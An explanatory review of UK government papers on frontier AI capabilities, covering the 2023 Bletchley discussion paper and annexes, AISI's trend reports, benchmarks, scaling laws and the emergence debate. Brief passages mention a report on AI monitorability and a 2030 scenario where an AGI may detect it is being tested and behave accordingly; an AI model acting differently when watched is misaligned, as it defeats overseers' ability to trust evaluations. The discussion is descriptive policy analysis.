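# UK government papers on frontier AI capabilities, from the 2023 Bletchley discussion paper to the AI Security Institute's trend reports

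## What the papers are and the terms they use

Since October 2023 the UK government has published a series of papers on what the most advanced AI models can do and how quickly they are improving. The first of the two main papers, *Frontier AI: capabilities and risks*, was a discussion paper published that month for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The second, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, was published in December 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a testing and research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. AISI added shorter reports on single trends during 2026. The biggest difference between the papers is that the government based the first mostly on research already published by universities, companies and independent groups, while AISI based the later ones mainly on its own tests. This affects how far an outsider can check them.

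### From the Bletchley paper to the trend reports

The UK government's web page for *Frontier AI* (2023) dates the discussion paper to 25 October, but the text of the accompanying government press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, gives Thursday 26 October, the day Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, made a speech about AI. The web page for the press release also has the earlier date, so both documents probably went online the evening before the speech. The intended readers were the people due at Bletchley on 1 and 2 November (governments, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers), according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the event.

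The UK government's press release described a report in three parts. The main paper covers current capabilities, how they might improve, and the risks. The second part covers the safety and security risks of generative AI up to 2025 and draws on sources that include intelligence assessments. The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, wrote the third, on future risks and on scenarios for 2030. In April 2025, the government added a fuller scenarios report as Annex C. "Annex A" refers to the Government Office for Science report on the publication page, but in the main paper it refers to extra detail on capabilities such as computer vision, mathematics and robotics.

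The UK government names no individual author on the publication page for *Frontier AI* and states there that the paper "does not represent government policy". Eight outside experts commented on the text: Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), Sara Hooker (then at the AI company Cohere), Arvind Narayanan (Princeton University), William Isaac (Google DeepMind), Paul Christiano (Alignment Research Center), Irene Solaiman (Hugging Face), Alexander Babuta (Alan Turing Institute) and John McDermid (University of York). The publication page features their names prominently, but the acknowledgements state that the paper does not represent the panel's views and that its members "only provided comments for consideration". It would therefore be a mistake to cite a claim from the paper as British policy or as endorsed by the panel, and each claim is about as strong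 as the study in its footnote.

Even with those disclaimers, publication was out of the ordinary for a government. The AI Safety Institute itself called it an "unusual decision" in a progress report a few months later.

That institute is now called AISI. It grew out of a government team that began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce and later became the Frontier AI Taskforce, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Sunak announced the institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee from Michelle Donelan, then the science secretary. The discussion paper's press release has the same date. The government launched the institute on 2 November, the summit's second day, and said in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* that it was putting the taskforce on a permanent footing. Ministers presented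 the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (UK government, 2023), to Parliament as a command paper, a formal class of government document that does not include the discussion paper.

Low staffing at the time helps explain why the first paper reviewed other people's work. In the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), the institute's chair recalled that the science department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. Its home page in October 2026 listed over 100 technical staff.

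On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan as the minister responsible, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Older documents use the old name for the same organisation.

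The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first test results in a progress report on 20 May 2024, just before the second AI summit, in Seoul. That April it had tested publicly available models on cyber skills, chemistry and biology, autonomous work, and the safeguards meant to stop misuse. In the same report, AISI disclosed that it had already tested one frontier model before release, but it gave no results for that model. Later that year it published reports on single models, including Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and OpenAI's o1 in December, both tested jointly with its American counterpart.

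The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* also came out in May 2024. It surveyed the research literature with input from 30 countries. Bengio chaired it and AISI provided the secretariat. An international group had in effect taken over the job of summarising the published science for policymakers, which the British government had done alone in October 2023. AISI's own papers could then concentrate on its tests.

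Until the end of 2025, AISI had shared those results mainly inside government and with the AI companies, as it acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its first public overview was the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (D'Cruz, Pearson and colleagues, 2025), published on 18 December 2025. This time the authors are named, and they are a long list of AISI staff who drew on two years of work with more than 30 systems. The report was meant for the general public as well as governments and industry, a wider audience than in 2023. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), officials promised a summary that would "cut through hype and misinformation" and said that the government would use it to inform policy.

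Unlike the 2023 paper, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* carries no disclaimer about policy, and the government presents it as authoritative. But it is a government body's account of its own tests, and AISI cautions against reading it as a forecast or a full review of the literature. AISI does not label the models or companies on the report's charts, and it withholds details of its most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

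Each kind of evidence has a cost. A sceptical reader of the 2023 paper can follow a footnote to a published study and argue with it. A sceptical reader of the Trends Report mostly cannot, because many of the questions are private and the models anonymous. On the other hand, a literature review has to take whatever tests researchers happened to run, on whatever models they could get. AISI could put many models through its own tasks over two years, in some cases before the public had access to them, and for measuring a trend that is a real advantage. (The separation is not complete. For the gap between closed models and ones that anybody can download, AISI relied on outside data.)

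The 2026 reports are narrower. The blog index of the AI Security Institute (AISI), *Updates on AISI's work*, lists one from May on how fast the length of cyber tasks that models can complete is growing. Two more followed in the summer, one on how the computing power allowed during a test changes the measured result, and the other on how far open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, lag behind the leading models in cyber skills. The newest, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), is dated 2 December 2026 and covers how easily an overseer can catch an AI system doing something undesirable. These are AISI research publications, not statements of government policy. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, dated 29 November 2026, is instead direct advice to the head of government from AISI's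 directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). He asked for the letter to be made public, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) said in its December 2025 Trends Report that it aimed to publish regular editions. A year later there was no sign of a second. AISI's blog index listed none in late November 2026, and in early December its web pages still directed readers to the first. For now, the shorter reports provide updates on one subject at a time.

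### What counts as frontier AI

For the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most ...". In October 2023 these were mainly large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The government added that future frontier systems might use a different technology.

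The first condition excludes systems that are very strong at only one thing. The government's examples were AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins; and DALL·E 3, which makes pictures. This kept the paper to a manageable size, but more general systems are not always more dangerous, and a specialised biology model might matter more to a weapons expert than a chatbot does. AISI has not kept strictly to this limit. In October 2026 it published work on safeguards for open-weight protein models, which the 2023 definition would probably have excluded.

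The second condition changes over time. "Today's most advanced models" were different systems in October 2023 and December 2025, so a model can drop out of the category without changing, because better ones have appeared. According to the Trends Report, the most advanced models in late 2023 almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour or more, while the most advanced models in mid-2025 did so over 40% of the time. Both results are about frontier AI, but they describe different models. A statement that frontier AI "cannot yet" do something is therefore close to meaningless without a date.

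A relative definition of frontier AI makes sense because a fixed threshold, such as a particular test score, would have gone out of date within a year or two and left the government studying models that nobody considered advanced. But the definition sets no absolute level of ability, so it doesn't indicate how dangerous a model is. It also doesn't specify how close a model must be to the most capable ones. AISI's Trends Report uses a looser description, covering language models released between 2022 and October 2025 that represented the frontier and were most likely to end up in high-stakes use, with open models added where relevant.

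### The vocabulary of testing

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare different models. SWE-bench, a public benchmark that appears in the Trends Report, consists of real problems from open-source software projects. The model has to change the code to solve each problem, and it gets credit if the project's own tests then pass.

A raw score is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would get, which is the purpose of an *expert baseline*. AISI gave its private biology questions to people with PhDs or equivalent experience, and they scored 38%. It then reported that the best models beat this baseline by up to 60%. That is a proportion of the experts' score and works out at roughly 61% of the available marks. Someone who read it as 60 percentage points would imagine a nearly perfect 98%. (Elsewhere in the report AISI gives a lead of almost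 90% over a baseline of 44%, which could not possibly be percentage points.)

On its own, a language model answers a request with text and stops. A *scaffold* is software around the model that lets it keep going. As the UK government described it in 2023, the scaffold prompts the model to write a plan and then carry it out step by step, using tools such as a web browser. The best-known example at the time was AutoGPT. A model and its scaffold together make an "agent". The agents of 2023 worked poorly, often getting stuck in loops or failing at a crucial step.

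At each step the model reads and writes text, which developers count in tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The *token budget* is the limit on how many tokens the model may use in one attempt. In one cyber experiment, the AI Security Institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt and found that an improved scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an ordinary one to reach a 25% success rate. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget.

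*Elicitation* is the effort that testers put into getting a model's best performance. It can be as simple as adding a phrase. The 2023 paper cites the finding that models do markedly better on maths and logic problems when told to think "step by step". Elicitation can also take longer. For that cyber experiment, AISI spent two weeks refining the scaffold's instructions and tools, and the same underlying model's score rose by nearly 10 percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the skill or that nobody found the right way to ask. AISI accepts that it may be underestimating what models can do, partly for this reason.

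*Saturation* happens when the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. If two models get 97 and 98 questions right out of 100, the difference may be due to luck or a badly written question. AISI raised the possibility of saturation with SWE-bench, where agents with elaborate scaffolds had long beaten the same models with simple ones, but the gap had begun to close. Scaffolds might have come to matter less, or both groups might have been nearing the maximum score, and AISI could not tell which. Harder tests delay saturation, but sometimes only briefly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for models to attack. In December 2026 it reported that OpenAI's models had solved it the first time it was used, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This does not yet show saturation, because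 AISI still planned to try other companies' models on the test. If they also solve it, the test will still be able to rank models by how long they take, but not by whether they succeed.

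## Published benchmarks and scaling studies in the 2023 discussion paper

The UK government had no test results of its own, so in its 2023 discussion paper, *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI*, it used a handful of charts and examples to argue that AI was improving quickly and would continue to. Some show what AI systems had recently managed to do. The rest relate a model's performance to the computing power ("compute") used to train it, and most of the argument about the future depends on them. The examples are not a balanced sample. The original PDF is subtitled "A discussion paper on the need for further research into AI risk", and officials wrote in the introduction that they had focused on evidence for risks.

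### Milestones, sample answers and exams

Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compiled a timeline of notable AI achievements with eight entries between April 2022 and August 2023. In order, they are generating realistic pictures from text prompts, finding new algorithms for multiplying matrices, ranking above the median in programming competitions, scoring above the median on American university admissions tests, passing the US medical licensing exam, explaining jokes, summarising whole books, and analysing data with graphs.

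As evidence of speed, the timeline is weak. It contains only successes and doesn't show how large each step was. The dates also depend on which publication one chooses. In the timeline, explaining jokes dates from March 2023, but elsewhere in the paper the UK government supports the same ability with a 2022 publication about Google's PaLM model. And the first entry is an image generator, a kind of system that the government had said the paper would not cover. (A grid of nine generated images, from a pixelated face in 2014 to a Pomeranian on a throne in 2022, has the same problem.)

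A second illustration compares how three OpenAI models responded when asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail stably. GPT-2, from 2019, did not answer the question and instead produced text like the end of a forum post, inviting readers to leave a comment. GPT-3, from 2020, gave a stacking order, but it put nine loose eggs on top of a book and a bottle on top of the eggs. GPT-4, from 2023, laid the book flat on a table and arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square with some space between them, which might work.

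GPT-4's answer is clearly better than GPT-2's, but one answer per model can't show how often each model gets such questions right. The UK government took GPT-4's answer from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper whose title suggests what the example was meant to illustrate. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 only to continue a text, but had also trained GPT-4 to follow instructions. Part of the gap may reflect that training rather than a difference in understanding of eggs.

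The exam results are better evidence because they include scores and human comparisons. Most come from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. On calculus questions, GPT-3.5 did worse than most human candidates, while GPT-4, released months later, scored around the median. OpenAI was reporting on its own product, but a bigger problem is that examiners design exams for people. Someone who passes a medical licensing exam can usually do many related things that the exam doesn't test. A model that passes might not be able to, especially if its training data included similar questions.

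ARC Evals, a testing team that later became METR, gave open-ended tasks closer to ordinary work to four agents built on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. The agents were inconsistent at listing the top ten BBC news articles, failed to identify a company's recent hires and struggled to use many websites and programs. The UK government's discussion paper cites this study for two different claims. The main text cites it to support the claim that agents can find specific information on the internet, while a footnote about long tasks cites it as evidence that they are unreliable. Both readings are defensible, since agents can succeed at some searches and fail at others. But neither passage gives a success rate, and a reader who follows only the first reference will get too favourable an impression of the agents.

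### From compute to benchmark scores

The UK government expected rapid progress to continue for several years. Its reasoning was roughly that more compute and data make a model better at predicting the next word of a text, and that models that predict better tend to score higher on benchmarks. Companies were about to spend much more on compute, so the government expected benchmark scores to keep rising, and with them the range of things that models can do.

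The link between compute and prediction error is well supported. Prediction error, or loss, is high when a model gave a low probability to the word that came next. The graph in the discussion paper comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a 2022 study in which Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models. The models had from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. Error fell as compute increased, following a regular curve known as a scaling law. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reports that such curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, a factor of ten million. The government still called the trend's duration uncertain.

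Models trained with the same amount of compute can differ clearly in ability. The Hoffmann study's main finding was that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, one of the two benchmarks in the discussion paper, which was about 7 points more than Gopher, according to the conference version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Compute-Optimal Large Language Model Training* (Hoffmann, 2022).

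The UK government printed an Epoch graph next to the error curve. It shows that the compute OpenAI used for its GPT models grew exponentially from 2018 to 2023, but it doesn't measure what the models could do. The government put the growth in training compute across the whole field at a factor of 55 million over the previous decade, or roughly sixfold a year. According to a footnote on the causes, spending tripled each year while the price of compute fell by about 30%, which gives only a little over fourfold a year. The two estimates may cover different periods, but this isn't clear from the text.

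The discussion paper's evidence that benchmark scores rise with training compute is a graph from Owen's 2023 paper, *Extrapolating performance in language modeling benchmarks*. The graph covers two broad benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench.

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) is a test of wide knowledge and problem-solving in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history, computer science and law, introduced by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions, according to *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) dataset*, a catalogue entry from TIB, a German science library. The score is the share of questions the model gets right. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. In 2020 the largest version of GPT-3 beat guessing by almost 20 percentage points, while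 most other recent models hardly beat it. People without special knowledge got 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that specialists would get 89.8%.

The Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-Bench) is much more varied. Its contributors supplied over 200 tasks, including three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word, reading phonetic symbols and answering questions in Persian. Some tasks are multiple choice. Others require the model to write an answer that exactly matches the expected text, and some have their own scoring rules.

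An average over so many different tasks can hide sudden jumps on individual ones. If a model went from failure to success on each of 200 tasks in a single jump, but at a different amount of compute for each task, the average would still climb smoothly. The UK government acknowledged this difference, writing that average performance improves "fairly predictably" with scale, while improvement on specific real-world problems is much harder to predict. Owen's graph is therefore reasonable evidence that scores on broad tests would go up, but it doesn't show when a model will gain a particular skill.

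The graph also does not fully establish that lower prediction error raises the scores. Wei and colleagues plotted MMLU scores for Gopher and Chinchilla against prediction error on a collection of Wikipedia text, and the plot looked much like the one against compute. They noted that error and compute were correlated in those models but might not be in future ones. Comparing models from different developers is even harder, since a model may predict Wikipedia well only because it trained on more text of that kind.

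### What further growth would cost

Continued growth in compute depends partly on money. The UK government argued that spending, hardware, algorithms and improvements after training each contribute independently to AI progress, so a limit on any one of them was unlikely to stop it. But in a footnote, it called higher spending the most significant recent driver of the growth in compute. A limit on spending would therefore slow progress more than the main text implies.

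That footnote also starts from a reported $50 million for the compute to train GPT-4, assumes that spending triples every year for seven years, and arrives at $150 billion. Tripling $50 million seven times gives only about $109 billion. Spending would have to grow by a factor of about 3.14 a year to reach $150 billion, so the footnote may have rounded the growth rate in the text but not in the calculation.

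In the main text, the UK government wrote that developers would have to spend "hundreds of billions of pounds" on a single training run to keep up the pace past 2030. At about $1.20 to the pound, $150 billion is £125 billion and $109 billion is around £90 billion. Costs would have to triple for another year to reach the main text's figure. The starting point matters even more. Elsewhere the government cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which may cover more than the final training run. Seven years of tripling from $100 million gives about $219 billion.

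The government was still right to say that growth at this rate could not continue past 2030 without new approaches, because a training run would strain any company whether it cost $109 billion or $219 billion. It made a similar point about high-quality text, which developers would also need much more of. But the error went into a government publication and was still there after the April 2025 update, and a range would have been more honest than a single figure.

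### The dispute over sudden abilities

For safety, changes in individual abilities matter more than changes in the average. If a model can gain a dangerous skill that smaller models show no sign of, a government that tests only today's models may get no warning. The discussion paper illustrates this possibility with graphs from Wei and colleagues, who call an ability "emergent" if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do. In their graphs, models do no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then performance climbs steeply.

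GPT-3 got almost no answers right on a test of simple addition, subtraction and multiplication until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in the 13-billion-parameter version. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about five times as much compute. On a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same general design and far more compute.

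Wei's blog post *137 emergent abilities of large language models* draws 118 of its entries from two benchmarks, 67 from BIG-Bench and 51 from MMLU. The discussion paper uses the same two benchmarks to show predictable improvement. MMLU as a whole is also one of the eight main examples of emergence in the paper by Wei and colleagues. Models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better. The same data can fit both descriptions, sudden and predictable, when there are only a few models to plot, since a steady climb with a gap in the middle looks like a jump.

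In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of *L* parts, such as the digits of a sum, and that the model gets each part right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. The average number of wrong parts is *L*(1 − *p*). As models grow, *p* rises gradually and the number of errors falls gradually, but the share of perfect answers behaves very differently. For a task with ten steps, the figures are:

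| Success rate on each step | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 3% | 3 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |

A tester who counts only perfect answers would see almost no improvement as the success rate on each step rose from 50% to 70%. On a hundred test questions, a model at 50% would probably score zero, and one at 60% quite possibly would too. Then, as the success rate on each step rose from 80% to 95%, the score would rise from 11% to 60%, and the tester could easily conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that errors in real models are not independent, but they found that the simple formula reproduced the general shape of the published jumps.

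Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on the GPT-3 family. When they counted only perfect answers, performance on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they counted wrong symbols in the same outputs, the improvement was smooth. With a larger set of test questions, they also found that the small models performed above chance. They produced artificial jumps in image-recognition networks by giving credit only when a network classified several images correctly in a row.

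Their evidence from BIG-Bench is broader but harder to interpret. Of the emergent abilities that Wei had marked by hand, more than 92% appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. How telling this is depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules in the first place. Schaeffer and colleagues also warned that with at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about 10 model families, some apparent jumps will turn up by luck. (They put the number of combinations at about a million. Their own figures multiply to 88,000, which is still plenty.)

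Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". He and his co-authors are more careful in the paper, where they write that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. They also could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which were private at the time. Several of the best-known examples of emergent abilities come from these models.

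Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that prediction error fell in small models while scores stayed near chance. They thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice and other classification tasks, which don't require a long answer that a single mistake would make wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice scoring is also all-or-nothing, because a model scores 1 if it gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 if it doesn't. They rescored LaMDA with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

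Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully ruled out emergence. Du and colleagues also used the Brier score in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), but got the opposite result. They tested models throughout training on MMLU and C-Eval, two exam-style benchmarks. Accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve only once prediction error had fallen below a certain level. This also complicates the government's argument about compute, because a model's predictions could improve for some time without affecting its benchmark score.

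Later experiments on small models support the same conclusion. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports on models trained to add numbers from different random starting settings. Their results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring could not be the whole cause. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary. These experiments do not show whether the same happens in models thousands of times larger.

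The largest comparison gives less support for sudden jumps in ability. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate over such jumps, describes a re-analysis of two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. None of the twelve benchmarks, including MMLU, showed the classic sharp transition. This is evidence against jumps being the normal pattern, although pooling so many different models could blur jumps that occur at different sizes.

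Technical overviews from 2026 have not settled whether emergent abilities appear suddenly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents the suddenness as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, says a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds when the scoring rule, prompt and data subset are changed, and if there is evidence of a mechanism inside the model. On the evidence so far, scoring rules probably explain many of the published jumps, but not all.

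This matters less to a government than one might expect, because officials who worry about cyber-attacks care whether a model can complete an entire attack, which is an all-or-nothing measure. Smooth progress on the separate steps helps them anticipate that only if somebody measures the steps early and knows what level is enough for a complete attack. Wei and colleagues had smooth error curves for their six tasks and still could not predict when the ability would appear. The amount of compute isn't a reliable warning sign either. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance while larger versions of LaMDA and GPT-3 did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data.

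The UK government handled the dispute fairly in its text. It cited both sides, called the interpretation contested and concluded that nobody could reliably predict which specific abilities a new model would gain. That conclusion holds whichever side is right. But the graphs beside it come only from Wei and colleagues, so a reader who only skims the charts would not learn about the dispute.

### The limits the paper admits

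The UK government acknowledged the models' weaknesses and described a continuing debate over whether they reason or mostly combine memorised material with simple rules of thumb. It cited PaLM's explanations of new jokes as evidence of reasoning. It also cited studies that pointed the other way, in which models did worse on reworded questions, used shortcuts that would fail on similar problems, or could not apply what they had learned in very basic ways. One of these studies found that a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that "B is A".

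Models also invented facts and stated them confidently. The government's example was Galactica, a scientific model that Meta withdrew after three days. Models were also unreliable on long tasks such as writing a novel, and they lacked the detailed knowledge of a particular company or project that many jobs require. The government suggested remedies for each weakness but left open whether any would work.

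Memorisation could have inflated both the exam results and the MMLU scores, though the government did not make this connection explicit. If a model's training data included a test question, or one very like it, its score overstates how well it would do on a new one.

But the UK government also warned that models might be more capable than tests show. Better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning data can improve a model after it has been trained, as can having several AI systems work together. None of these needs much compute, so many people with access to a model could make such improvements cheaply.

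The warning is sensible, but one of its references is odd. The UK government cites the "A is B" study to support the statement that people often discover surprising capabilities after release, but that study is about a surprising failure.

The discussion paper described safety testing as "ad-hoc, with no established standards, scientific grounding or engineering best practices". Testers could observe how a model responded to particular inputs, but they couldn't try every input and had no reliable way to predict its responses to the rest. They couldn't yet rely on examining the model's internal workings instead, because researchers had explained only a small fraction of the behaviour of toy models.

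The paper also has gaps that the government did not mention. It has no table of scores, and the main text doesn't give any model's score on MMLU or BIG-Bench, so readers have to estimate it from a graph. There are no error bars either, which makes it hard to tell real differences between models from noise. A summary for ministers doesn't need every number, but without a few of them nobody could use the paper as a baseline for measuring how far models had come two years later.

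### MMLU and BIG-Bench in 2025 and 2026

MMLU was already close to saturation when the discussion paper came out. OpenAI had reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, about three points below the estimate for human specialists.

By 2025, researchers often ranked models on harder versions of older benchmarks. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* includes two leaderboard snapshots. The smaller uses the original MMLU, while the larger uses its more difficult successor, MMLU-Pro, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a selection of the more difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Researchers still use the original MMLU to study small models, which find it difficult. In one experiment described in the survey, researchers continued training two small Qwen models, with about 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, from 80 random starting points and on different mixtures of news text and MMLU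 practice questions. The original test is now of little use for frontier models, and AISI used newer public benchmarks, such as SWE-bench, in its 2025 Trends Report.

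## Expert judgement, intelligence assessment and scenarios in the 2023 annexes

The charts in the main paper show what models had already done. The government had to rely much more on judgement to assess what models might do next and who might misuse them, and it put most of that judgement in three annexes. These contain expert opinions, an assessment that draws partly on secret intelligence, and five scenarios for 2030. Many of the dates in the annexes have now passed, so some of the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

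### Annex A and its 50 named experts

The UK Government Office for Science produced *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) by reading published research and consulting more than 50 experts between April and September 2023. The acknowledgements name 50 people. Seven worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and most of the others were academics. Officials from across government also contributed, including staff from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

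Readers can look up the annex's more than 180 references, but not the conversations. The office didn't say who held which view, and it rarely indicated how many people agreed. The estimates it reported for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks, ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never.

The office acknowledged that numerical forecasts often over- or underestimate technological progress and can draw on too narrow a pool of experts. It also warned that AI companies have a commercial interest in keeping people excited about their technology, and that this was "highly likely" to influence what people in the industry said, both in private and in public. The warning applies to the annex itself, which had seven contributors from one company. The office didn't say who held which opinion, so readers can't allow for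 this influence.

Some of the conclusions are also weaker than they sound. The office found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future AI could threaten humanity's existence, and added that many experts thought this very unlikely. Someone who puts the probability at one in a million and someone who puts it at one in three could both agree that the evidence doesn't rule it out.

### Annex B and its probability scale

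The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is much shorter and gives readers less to check. It forecast that cyber-attacks, fraud, impersonation and child sexual abuse images would be the most likely and most damaging risks up to 2025, and that AI would help less skilled attackers most. It said AI could help people assemble knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but that getting materials, equipment and hands-on skill would remain an obstacle. It did not cover military uses.

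The paper drew on existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert views and publicly available information. It gave no references and didn't specify which kind of source supported each judgement. Secrecy is justified where naming an intelligence source could expose it, but it leaves readers outside government unable to tell whether, for example, the warning about criminals cloning voices came from an intercepted message or a newspaper.

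In its press release for the summit, the UK government made the role of intelligence look larger than it was. The subheading described the whole publication as drawing on intelligence assessments, but the list of its three parts further down gives that description only to Annex B. The main paper relies on public studies, cited in footnotes.

Annex B has one advantage over the other papers, a scale that defines its probability terms as percentages. "Remote chance" means 0–5%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "likely" 55–75%, "highly likely" 80–90% and "almost certain" 95–100%. The scale matters most for "unlikely", which many people would read as "no". When the UK government judged that generative AI was "unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025", it meant there was a 25–35% chance that this would happen.

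The scale doesn't cover "could" or "has the potential to", which many of the more alarming sentences use. The deadline is also unclear, because it is "by 2025" or "to 2025" in some places and "over the next 18 months" in others, which would end in April 2025. The main paper repeats almost word for word Annex B's judgement that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make things easier for less sophisticated attackers, but its glossary doesn't explain that "almost certainly" means a probability of at least 95%.

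### Annex C and the five scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024) is dated January 2024, but the government didn't publish it until April 2025. Annex A had already included short versions of the same scenarios and a promise that the full report would follow "shortly".

The Government Office for Science built the scenarios from five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, which replaced the scenarios in June 2026, describes the procedure in more detail. Each uncertainty had two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Staff compared every outcome with every other and threw out combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

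The office gave each scenario a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on every uncertainty:

| Uncertainty | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

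In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine existing systems into highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and accidents and attacks follow before anyone is ready for them. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, a few large companies control narrower systems that work as intended but put people in IT, accounting and transport out of work. In the Wild West scenario, there are many moderately capable systems from many countries, and the police can't keep up with the fraud. In the Knife's Edge scenario, a big company launches something it calls AGI, and evaluators can't tell whether it is behaving well or has detected that they are testing it. In AI Disappoints, models keep making mistakes and failing at tasks with several steps, and investors move on to fusion and quantum computing.

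None of the five scenarios is pleasant, because the office wanted ministers to test policies against difficult conditions. It therefore left out mostly favourable futures and assumed that the UK government would do nothing new. Cooperation between countries never scores above 3, and reaches 3 only in the scenario with the weakest AI. As a result, the five scenarios are more pessimistic than a fair sample of possible futures would be.

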